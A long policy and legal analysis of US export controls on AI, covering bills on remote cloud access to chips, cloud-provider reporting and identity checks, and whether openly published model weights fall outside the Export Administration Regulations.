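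Allied governments also have an objection. Datasection, a Japanese company, rented chips to Tencent from outside the United States. A rule under either bill could require it to get an American license for that service, even if Japan had no objection. Supporters can point out that the United States already controls what foreign owners do with American chips, such as reselling them. The Senate bill would have Commerce recommend ways to increase cooperation with other countries, but neither bill would require their consent.

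Opponents can also argue that a statute is unnecessary. BIS can already block support for weapons and military intelligence through the US-person controls, and its November 2026 rule restricts the largest rentals abroad by controlling the chips. On this view, the remaining gap is mainly commercial work on American servers, where the provider is subject to US law and can cut the customer off. This argument will not persuade someone who sees China's commercial AI progress itself as the threat, but it is more persuasive to someone who wants to stop specific military uses.

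### Reporting suspicious customers

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

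The sponsors say current law prevents companies from giving the government their customers' content or records. They probably mean the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts such disclosures by providers. A provider that suspects a customer of training a weapons model may therefore hesitate to tell BIS. The bill would remove that legal risk without requiring a license for any rental.

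Reports could make BIS's existing powers more useful. If a provider reported that a customer in Chengdu seemed to be working for military intelligence, BIS could combine the report with its own intelligence and send "is informed" letters to every provider the customer might try next.

A provider has commercial reasons not to report a customer that rents thousands of chips. Reporting also carries a legal risk, because it creates a record of what the provider knew. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a provider that is aware of a high probability of military-intelligence use already needs a license to continue. If the Cloud Security Act did not protect providers from having their reports used as evidence against them, some would prefer to close the account without reporting it.

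Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. IANS describes a weaker bill, under which reporting is voluntary. Identity verification was the purpose of an earlier BIS proposal.

### Identifying cloud customers under emergency powers

In January 2024, BIS proposed that American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have collected details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have reported to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign persons, or in countries where many people used American servers for attacks.

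BIS based this proposal on two executive orders rather than on ECRA. President Trump's January 2021 order called for identity checks, and President Biden's October 2023 order added the reports on AI training. Both orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions.

IEEPA suits cloud services better than ECRA does in one way. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can regulate transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, so BIS did not have to show that anyone exported an item. But the measure has to address the declared emergency, which in this case was foreign hacking, declared by President Obama in 2015. The proposal was originally a way to find hackers who rented American servers under false names, and limiting China's computing power was not its stated purpose.

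The comment period closed in April 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left the 2021 order in force. In June 2026, FDD Action was still calling on the government to require identity checks by cloud providers.

Identity checks would help enforce any rule based on a customer's headquarters, including the November 2026 rule and both versions of RASA. On their own, they would not stop an honest Chinese customer from renting, and a determined one could still rent through a front company with genuine papers. They are therefore better used to support a license requirement than to replace it.

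### What the bill would add to the November 2026 rule

McCormick's office announced S. 3519 in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), using the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. The November 2026 rule now covers most large rentals of that kind. If the rule had been in place in December 2025, the sponsors would have needed a different example, most obviously a Chinese firm renting a similar cluster in Virginia.

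Both bills would let BIS require a license for large rentals in the United States, which the November rule does not cover. They would also give BIS more power over operators abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator has served the Shanghai company since 2024 and keeps doing so after its grace period ends in February 2027. At present, BIS threatens such an operator with future export restrictions. Under either bill, BIS could write a rule requiring a license for the continuing service itself, and could then fine the operator for providing it without one.

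Under a new statute, BIS could also choose a lower threshold and apply it directly to the rental. It could lower the limit in the November rule today, but it still couldn't require a license without a shipment or a change of use. The House text would also let BIS control cloud access to things other than chips, such as chip design software.

In three respects, the Senate text would give BIS less authority than it already has under the November rule. The text covers four countries plus Hong Kong and Macau, while the rule covers Macau and every country in Country Group D:5. The text also requires a finding of demonstrated risk, unlike the rule, and its authority over remote access would expire after ten years. BIS would therefore have reason to keep the November rule even if Congress passed S. 3519.

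Neither bill would do much about customers who lie. A smuggler who can hide the buyer of a chip can also hide the user of a server, probably more easily, since there is no hardware to ship.

### The annual defense bill

S. 3519 went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields reported at the end of July 2026 that the Senate had not yet voted on it. The firm suggested that RASA might become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Sponsors often attach bills to the NDAA that would have trouble getting a vote of their own.

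The provision seems to have reached the NDAA through a different bill. In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts chip sales to China, into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the act also addressed Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, in language that McCormick supported.

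The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the NDAA on December 8. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that it would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). McGuire is not neutral, since he signed the February letter supporting RASA. If he is right, the NDAA would go further than either version of RASA in one important way, because both versions would let BIS choose not to act.

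The provision may still apply in fewer places than RASA. If it covers only overseas data centers, as Faisal's description suggests, it would give much of the November 2026 rule a stronger legal basis but would not affect the rental in Virginia. The House could vote on the NDAA within days of its release, but the Senate and the president would also have to approve it. If Congress does not pass the separate RASA bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

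## The view that openly published model weights are outside the regulations

An American laboratory does not need an export license from BIS to post a model's weights on a public website where anyone is free to download them and pass them on. The regulations exclude published material, under a rule much older than large language models. The exclusion applies however capable the model is and whoever downloads it.

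The dispute over openly published model weights is about whether BIS regulates the files at all. Unlike with cloud computing, the meaning of "export" is not at issue, because every foreign download sends a copy out of the country.

### How the exclusion works

Part 734 of the EAR excludes information and software that "are published" from what is "subject to the EAR". eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as published once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

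BIS's examples of publication include public libraries, open conferences and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". A model on an ordinary public download page fits the last example well. The examples follow the words "such as", so other ways of reaching the public can count too.

Material can qualify for the exclusion even if it is sold. In questions and answers printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS told a seller of software and databases that it needed no license if its price did not exceed the cost of production and distribution. The current text, which dates mostly from 2016, covers subscriptions open to anyone who wants to "obtain or purchase" the material and sets no price limit. A developer could therefore sell its weights to anyone and they would still count as published, as long as buyers could give copies away, though few developers would want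 to sell on those terms.

### Entity List companies, embargoed countries and Treasury

The export license requirements of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apply to items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items outside that category "are not affected by these regulations" (Part 734). On this view, published weights are outside it, so the laboratory that releases them does not have to check the destination, the customer or the end use. It needs no BIS license even if a Chinese company on the Entity List or a university in an embargoed country downloads the weights.

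The exclusion covers the published file, but not all of the laboratory's other dealings with people who download it. If its engineers privately teach an Entity List company unpublished methods for retraining the model, they export technology and may need a license. The US-person controls could also apply if the engineers help a foreign military intelligence service adapt the model. BIS's policy of leaving work on published software alone would be weak protection in that case.

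A file's status under the EAR does not settle what Treasury sanctions prohibit, and BIS warns in Part 734 that other agencies may control the same items and activities. A laboratory that posts weights publicly is not obviously dealing with any particular sanctioned company, but it would be if it signed a support contract with one. The emergency powers statute behind most sanctions has its own exemption for informational materials, which does not use the EAR's definition of "published", so the two questions require separate legal analysis.

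### Software, technology or neither

Model weights seem to fit better under technology than under software, but BIS has not been consistent. Its AI Diffusion Rule put weights in the technology group while describing AI models as "software programs."

Whether model weights count as software, technology or neither hardly matters if anyone can download them, because published software and published technology are both outside the EAR. Information that is neither software nor technology is outside the EAR whether or not it is published. Classification matters more for a private transfer, where the laboratory would need to show that its weights were neither software nor technology to keep them outside the EAR.

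The exclusion does not cover commodities, so it would fail only if weights were a commodity. Posting the blueprint of a machine takes the blueprint out of the EAR but does not change the machine's status. BIS evidently accepted that weights can be published, because its entry for weights exempted any model that had been "published" as section 734.7 defines the word. The exemption counts against a possible argument that weights resemble a manufactured product because BIS's rule for weights made abroad treated the data center as a plant. BIS has since repealed the entry, so it is now only evidence of how BIS reads its rules.

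Posting a model's weights does not publish its training code, its data or its next version. If an American company downloads published weights, retrains them and does not release the result, the new weights are subject to the EAR because they are unpublished and in the United States.

### Licenses, accounts and banned users

Developers often call a model "open" while attaching conditions to the download. Whether the weights still count as "published" under section 734.7 depends on what those conditions do. The section does not define "restrictions", so the readings below are inferences from its wording.

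| Condition on the download | Are the weights published? |
|---|---|
| The user clicks to accept a license that requires copyright notices on any copies | Very likely, because anyone can still pass copies on |
| The license forbids certain uses, such as writing malware | Probably, because the condition limits use and not distribution |
| The user must register, but the site accepts everyone | Probably, as with a library that issues cards to all comers |
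| The developer reviews each request and refuses some | Probably not, because the weights are not available to the public |
| The license forbids passing copies to anyone else | No |
| The license forbids giving copies to certain companies or countries | Doubtful, because this restricts further dissemination |

BIS seems unlikely to have meant to count even the first condition as a restriction, though a very strict reader might, since a person who strips out the notices may not distribute copies. That reading would make much ordinary open-source software subject to the EAR, even though BIS listed internet posting as an example of publication.

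The last condition is harder to meet because a developer worried about export law may ban users in China or on US restricted-party lists. That ban may keep the weights from counting as published and so leave them subject to the EAR. The developer could reply that its license only repeats what the law already requires, but this is circular, because the EAR would not restrict those users if the weights were published.

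For most models, losing the exclusion has little practical effect, because the weights are EAR99 and usually need no license. But the developer has to screen the people who download the weights, which it would not have to do after a fully open release.

A controlled release can also become publication later. Suppose a developer approves each download by hand but lets recipients redistribute the weights freely. Once a recipient posts a copy on a public site, anyone can get the weights and pass them on, and the developer's approval process no longer matters legally for those weights.

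### Testers and leaks

A laboratory may send a model's weights to outside testers before releasing it. Section 734.7 treats some material as published before it is public, if the author submits it intending to make it public once it is accepted for publication or presentation. The recipient must be a co-author, an editor or reviewer of a journal or similar publication, a researcher doing fundamental research, or an organizer of an open conference. The material can be a manuscript, a "computer-readable dataset", algorithms or "some other representation of knowledge".

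Weights might fit that last phrase. A laboratory that sends them to a university group in Toronto, for research the group will publish and ahead of a planned open release, can reasonably argue that the provision covers the transfer. The argument is weaker if the laboratory wants the test results before deciding whether to release the model. The provision allows for the chance that a journal will reject a manuscript, but the author must already intend to make the material public. The list of recipients does not include a commercial security firm that tests the model under contract or a cloud company preparing to host it, so the laboratory should treat sending weights to either as an ordinary private transfer. If the testers only query the model over a network, the laboratory does not send them the weights, which mostly avoids the problem.

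An ordinary release has a similar gap. If the laboratory uploads its weights to a server abroad a week before the download page opens, it exports an unpublished file. This will rarely matter for EAR99 weights.

It is less clear whether leaked weights count as published. Suppose an employee copies a closed model's weights and posts them on a file-sharing site. Section 734.7 does not require the owner to be the one who makes the material public, and in practice anyone can now download the file, which favors treating the weights as published. But the owner never agreed to the release, and copyright or trade-secret law may still restrict copying, so BIS could argue that the public did not receive the weights "without restrictions".

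The first reading seems better for weights that have spread widely, because a license requirement cannot stop a foreign company from getting a file it can already download. But an American company asked to send leaked weights to an Entity List customer would be unwise to rely on that reading. Theft alone also does not make weights published. In January 2025, BIS included "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among those who could use a closed model, so it still regarded a stolen model as closed while only the thieves had it.

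### ECCN 4E091

BIS has written only one general control on model weights, ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the "parameters" of a model, meaning any value learned in training, if training the model took at least 10²⁶ operations. The total included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks, but not collecting and preparing the data. 25,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit rate take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

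BIS chose computing power as its measure because developers know the amount in advance and, for a given design, it tracks performance reasonably well. It excluded smaller models from the controls because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

A developer needed a license to send the closed weights of a model above the threshold to any country. BIS would presumptively approve applications for 18 allied countries and territories, including Canada, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and presumptively deny the rest. A license exception let developers send weights to companies headquartered in those places without applying, if the recipient met security conditions. The exception also covered those companies' sites in most other countries, but not in China.

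Published weights were exempt, and BIS extended the exemption in two ways. The first protected people who retrain open models. A developer could add training to published weights and keep the result private, free of the control, up to a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure, *N*, is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one:

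allowance = max(2 × 10²⁵, 0.25 × *N*)

If *N* was 2 × 10²⁶, for example, the developer could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

BIS also tied the threshold for closed models to the same figure, so that in effect

threshold = max(10²⁶, *N*)

A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations was not controlled if the best open model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal or divert a closed model when a better one was free. The government would compare models on widely used benchmarks, and a developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do so.

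This made the control unusually sensitive to open releases. BIS did not require the best published model to be American, so a laboratory in any country could have loosened US controls on closed models by posting a stronger open one. The drafting was also imperfect, because BIS promised in its explanation to exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open model but compared training operations in the entry. A developer that wasted computing power could have exceeded *N*, and so needed a license, with a model weaker than the open one.

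### Weights trained abroad

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to extend ECCN 4E091 to foreign developers who had trained their model weights on controlled chips subject to the EAR. Nearly all advanced AI chips use American technology, so the rule would have covered most large closed models worldwide.

Suppose a laboratory in Abu Dhabi had trained a closed model on H100s with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no open model was as capable, and the laboratory wanted to send the weights to a company in Brazil. The use of H100s would have made the weights subject to the EAR, and the laboratory would have needed a US license that BIS would presumptively deny. The weights would have stayed covered even if the laboratory had finished the training on uncontrolled chips. But if the laboratory had posted the weights online, ECCN 4E091 would not have applied, and neither would the rule for foreign-made weights,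 which depended on that classification.

### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS gave practical reasons for the exemption in January 2025. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because developers of closed models had proprietary methods that got more out of the same computing power. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. With open weights, small research groups could study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, small companies could build products such as translation tools, and governments could examine the models' dangers for themselves.

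These are judgments about policy and the state of the technology, and BIS said it would keep watching the risks. It wrote that it was "not today imposing controls" on open weights, which suggests it thinks it could. Anyone who believes published weights are outside the EAR has to explain that wording, and also why BIS wrote an exemption for weights that would already be outside the EAR.

BIS was probably describing how it had chosen to write its regulations. It could have changed the definition of "published" in the same rule but did not, and it described the exemption as consistent with its "general practice". The exemption also went further than section 734.7, because it protected private models built on published ones. The episode therefore supports the view that published weights are outside the EAR as written, but it is poor evidence that BIS could never bring them under the regulations.

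### Non-enforcement, repeal and the June 2026 letter

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, companies did not yet have to comply with it, but the rule had legally been in effect since January 13, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. ECCN 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

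BIS took another 18 months to remove the entry, which it did in its November 2026 rule. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had earlier described the rulemaking as a plan to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS can still control closed weights, as shown by the "is informed" letter Anthropic received about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent the letter on June 12, 2026, and the letter's license requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog described it as unlikely that Commerce could have relied on an ECCN for the models. Commentators on the law and security site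 Lawfare found the government's probable legal framework "at least facially plausible", because the EAR cover intangible technology.

Commerce removed the restrictions in stages within weeks. Tech Policy Press reported a second letter that dropped the requirement for a list of trusted partners and for foreign employees, and on June 30 Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce had lifted the limits on both models. The first letter shows that BIS can restrict a particular company's unpublished weights without a control list entry. If Anthropic had already posted its weights for unrestricted download, they would have been outside the EAR, and BIS could not have imposed the requirement on them.

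### The same weights, held, sent and posted

Suppose a laboratory in California has used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model that is more capable than any published model. No ECCN describes the weights today, and BIS has not sent the laboratory a letter. The Entity List company in the table is listed for all items subject to the EAR. The last column shows what would have happened if BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091.

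| What the laboratory does | Result in December 2026 | Result under ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on its own servers in California | Subject to the EAR, but no license, because nothing leaves | The same |
| Sends them to a software company in Toronto | An export of EAR99 weights; no license unless the laboratory knows of a prohibited end use | A license, unless the Canadian company qualified for the exception and met the security conditions |
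| Sends them to an Entity List company in Shanghai | A license | A license, presumptively denied |
| Posts them for anyone to download and share | Not subject to the EAR; no license, even if the Shanghai company downloads them | The same |

If the laboratory posts the weights on Monday, it needs no BIS license to email the same file to the Shanghai company on Tuesday, because the file is already published. If it sends the email on Monday and posts the weights on Tuesday, the email is an unlicensed export, even though the company ends up with the same model.

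### Why control one transfer and not publication?

Critics find it perverse that the laboratory breaks the law if it gives its model to one Entity List company, but complies if it makes the model available to everyone, including that company, foreign armies and criminal groups. Open publication also produces both outcomes that BIS warned about in January 2025. BIS wrote that a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and that it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading after a single diversion.

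Defenders answer that the exclusion exists because a license requirement is pointless for material the public already has. Forbidding an American from mailing a paper to a foreign engineer achieves nothing if she can read it in a library, and the prohibition would burden teachers, publishers and scientists who have no interest in exports. Defenders also argue that a private transfer can give one rival an advantage that nobody else has, whereas a published model is also available to American companies, allied governments and security researchers.

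This is a good defense of the rule for material that is already public, but it works less well for the first release. Before the laboratory posts its weights, the Shanghai company cannot get them, and a license requirement might continue to prevent that. The exclusion protects the first posting as fully as it protects later copies. The argument about shared benefits is persuasive for a translation model, but much less so for a model that helps attackers more than defenders.

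Section 734.7 sets no minimum period for publication, so a company could in theory abuse the exclusion by posting its weights briefly so that one forbidden customer could download them. Most companies would not do this, because they would be giving a very expensive asset to all their competitors. That would not deter a developer that already plans to release its models openly.

BIS has not always accepted that posting a file should end its control over it. Certain files for making guns and some encryption software remain subject to the EAR even after someone puts them on a public website.

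## The view that BIS could bring published weights under control

BIS wrote the exclusion for published material, so on this view it can narrow the exclusion for model weights without a vote in Congress. It has already narrowed it for computer files used to make guns and for encryption source code. ECRA raises a harder legal question because it bars BIS from controlling certain "informational materials" whatever BIS's own regulations say.

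People who want BIS to control published weights often start from the gap between U.S. controls on chips and those on models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the United States has spent three years building controls to slow China's AI development while leaving most open-source AI outside them.

### A rule that BIS can rewrite

Section 734.7 exempts published material "except as set forth in paragraphs (b) and (c)", which deal with encryption and guns. BIS issued the current version in June 2016 and changed it in September 2016, January 2020 and April 2024, according to the eCFR. None of these changes needed a new statute. BIS could add a paragraph (d) for weights and put it into effect at once through an interim final rule, as it did for overseas data centers.

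ECRA's definitions seem to allow BIS to control published weights. They cover software and technology whether or not the public already has them, and the statute does not define "published". Cremean writes that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively, especially for emerging technologies.

ECRA has a separate process for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited this part of the statute, which allows "interim controls", in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. If BIS used the full process for open weights, it would have to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective,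 and a control on open weights would probably be the hardest to defend as a way to limit spread.

### The protection for informational materials

ECRA does protect some information, through a cross-reference to IEEPA, the emergency powers statute. Under 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), BIS may not use ECRA to control the export of an item that IEEPA exempts from the president's control. One of IEEPA's exemptions, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), known as the Berman Amendment, covers "information or informational materials" in any format, including publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

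The Harvard Law Review essay describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. That is true of the regulations' text, but the cross-reference brings the limit into the statute behind them. The two protections differ in ways that matter for weights:

| | "Published" exclusion, 15 CFR 734.7 | Informational materials, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it? | BIS | Congress |
| Does the material have to be public? | Yes | The text does not say so |
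| Does it mention software? | Yes | No |
| Does it mention model weights? | No | No |
| Main exceptions | Some encryption software; certain gun files | Exports controlled under parts of a 1979 export statute; material covered by espionage law |

BIS has two main ways around the Berman Amendment. The first is to argue that weights are not informational materials, because the statute's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, whereas a model is run by a computer. Treasury's Iran regulations give this some support, because they do not exempt exports of software subject to the EAR. But that helps BIS only if the weights are subject to the EAR, which is the point in dispute. A developer would answer that the statute protects "information" as well as informational materials, and that a file of numbers is information in any ordinary sense.

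BIS could also rely on the exception for controlled exports. The exception refers to two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, on national security controls and foreign policy controls. Congress repealed both sections when it passed ECRA in 2018, but left the reference in place. If the reference now means the equivalent controls under ECRA, BIS could escape the exemption by controlling weights for national security reasons, and the exemption would protect very little. If the reference lapsed with the old statute, even BIS's 2020 rule on gun files looks legally vulnerable.

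BIS has acted as though it has this power, but that does not settle what the statute means. Legion Legaltech, a company suing over the restrictions on Anthropic's models, has already invoked the exemption, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

### Files that make guns

Paragraph (c) of section 734.7 keeps certain files subject to the EAR after someone posts them online. The file must be software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, under one of four listed ECCNs. It must also be in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a machine that can make the part. One example is G-code, a list of movements for a machine tool. A drawing that a machinist has to interpret does not meet this condition.

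BIS treats posting such a file as a release to every country, so the person posting it needs a license first (International Trade Insights, 2021). BIS justified the control by citing "important U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). The State Department previously controlled these files, and an injunction delayed their transfer to Commerce until May 26, 2021, when a federal appeals court's decision took effect. From then on, people who wanted to post them had to apply to Commerce, according to a Federal Register (2021) notice.

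This is the better precedent for a control on weights. It shows that BIS considers itself able to require a license for an upload, and that it can single out a file based on what a machine does with it. Weights are also ready for a machine to use, since anyone with suitable hardware can load them and run the model.

But a gun file is used to make one kind of object, and that object already has an ECCN. A general-purpose model writes essays, translates text and fixes software, and it may also help someone attack a hospital's network. "Ready for insertion" separates dangerous gun files from harmless drawings, but nearly all weights are ready to run, so BIS would need another way to identify the dangerous ones.

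The gun precedent also does not show that such a control works. In 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, posted files for a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded their removal, but copies stayed in circulation.

### Encryption source code

Encryption code is the older precedent, though the government eventually gave up most of its control over it. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce. His executive order said the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any information it might convey. BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, kept encryption source code subject to the EAR even when the code was public.

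Posting the code on a website counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer", and current BIS regulations still contain this rule. In the 1990s, those precautions included checking that a download was going to a computer in the United States or Canada.

A printed book of the same code was exempt. In 1997 supporters of PGP, an encryption program, shipped its printed source code abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the working software.

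In January 2000 Commerce began letting people post encryption source code without a license or prior approval if they sent the government a copy or the web address. BIS dropped this notice requirement for most standard encryption in 2021, but section 734.7(b) still makes the exclusion for published encryption code depend on meeting BIS's conditions.

The history of encryption controls shows that BIS can control public code for years and can choose to require a notice instead of a license. But weights differ from encryption software in ways that weaken the comparison. Encryption software has a definite function and its own ECCN, 5D002, so programmers could usually tell whether the rule applied to them. The code was also short enough to print. Printing a 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight, with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters to a page, would take about 93 million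 pages, so printing would not be a practical way around a control on weights.

### What a control on weights might look like

If BIS removed weights from the exclusion, most would become EAR99 and need no license for most destinations. But if BIS treated an upload as a release to every country, as it does for gun files, the developer would also be exporting to embargoed countries such as Cuba and North Korea, and even a student posting a small spelling corrector might need a license. To avoid this, BIS would have to limit the rule to certain models or let developers comply by blocking downloads from those countries.

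For the models that remained, BIS could require a license before upload. But BIS would not know where a public download would go, who would use it or for what, so it would in effect be deciding whether a model may be published. It could approve the release after a delay or allow downloads only in some countries, though limiting downloads by country would end open release as developers understand it. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

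BIS could reuse the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that it set for closed models in 2025. But a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and publish the smaller one. If BIS counted only the smaller model's own training, that model might fall below the threshold while keeping much of the larger one's capability.

A capability threshold would track the danger more closely. BIS could, for instance, require a license for a model that scored above a set level on tests of hacking. Testers would have to assume that users will remove any safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that research in May 2026 showed this to be quick and easy for open models. Testers would also have to guess what capabilities further training could add. A developer might not know until shortly before release whether it needed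 a license.

BIS could also require American hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, to ask for proof of a license before accepting a large model and to take down unlicensed copies. A platform could recognize known files by their digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Hosts outside the United States would be harder for BIS to regulate, and file-sharing networks have no single operator to hold responsible.

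A notice rule modeled on the one for encryption would be the lightest option. Developers could send the government their weights 30 days before posting them, which would give officials time to test the model and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Unlike the encryption notice, this rule would need a waiting period to be of much use, and officials would still need some other power to stop a release that alarmed them.

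### Once copies exist

Any of these controls has to take effect before the weights are first uploaded publicly. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints.

BIS would legally keep its jurisdiction over the copies, so a student in Lyon who passed an unlicensed copy to a friend in Shanghai would be making a reexport, but BIS could not find most such transfers. A license requirement for models that people have already downloaded would mostly burden American companies that obey it. BIS would therefore have good reason to apply a new rule only to future releases.

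Even a strict rule would need to deal with leaks. If someone stole a controlled model's weights and posted them, BIS could remove the present doubt about leaked weights by continuing to treat the file as subject to the EAR. American security researchers would then need a license to send the file to foreign colleagues, even though criminals were already trading it.

### Bills in Congress

In May 2024 Representative Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act with members of both parties. The bill would have amended ECRA to let BIS control AI systems that had, or could foreseeably be modified to have, capabilities posing a serious national security risk, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, automating hacking or evading human control. It would also have let BIS restrict Americans' work on such systems with foreigners.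 The committee approved the bill by a wide margin that month, but the House never voted on it and it expired in January 2025.

Reuters reported at the time that the bill would remove obstacles in IEEPA to regulating exports of open-source AI. That suggests its drafters thought the informational-materials exemption was a problem for BIS. It does not prove they were right, since Congress sometimes legislates to prevent a lawsuit rather than to supply a missing power. Still, the bill is some evidence against the view that BIS needs only to add a paragraph to section 734.7.

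Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a blunter bill in January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban exports of AI technology to China, imports of AI technology developed there, and joint research. It has no exception for published models. An American laboratory could hardly post weights worldwide without some reaching China, and an American who downloaded a Chinese model might be importing it. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

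By December 2026 the more serious proposals were about AI safety, not exports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would create a regulator within Commerce and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Sponsors | Control before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government testing and safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft |
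| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Approval required before release | New bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards; power to block dangerous models | Revised bill |

If these bills apply to a developer that publishes its weights, they could stop the first upload whether or not posting counts as an export under the EAR, and whether or not any foreigner ever downloaded the file. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, the sponsors promise emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An emergency order could shut down a hosted model in minutes, but it would do little about weights that people already had. Most of the act's other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

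Congress has also considered the opposite approach, advancing a bill in September 2026 to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

### What the government has said

Federal policy has generally favored leaving open weights unrestricted, though officials have seldom promised to do so permanently. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of Commerce, finished a review that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, be ready to act, and judge the risks of open models against what people could already do with closed models and other existing technology.

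The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It said they could become global standards and described the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". Requiring developers to get a license before uploading weights would be hard to reconcile with that position. But the plan is a policy document, so BIS could depart from it without breaking any law.

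The administration kept to this position for American models in August 2026, when it completed guidelines for testing powerful models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the guidelines covered only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that submitting them was voluntary. An open model with the same abilities could therefore skip the review. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Support for open models had limits, however, as the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies that month, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

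Officials were much harsher about Chinese open models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation of American models. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". An Entity List designation would restrict what Americans could send to Moonshot, but it would not by itself stop them from downloading its published weights. Banning downloads would require a power over imports. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a 2019 executive order on information technology was designed for imports. But that order rests on IEEPA, whose protection for informational materials also covers imports.

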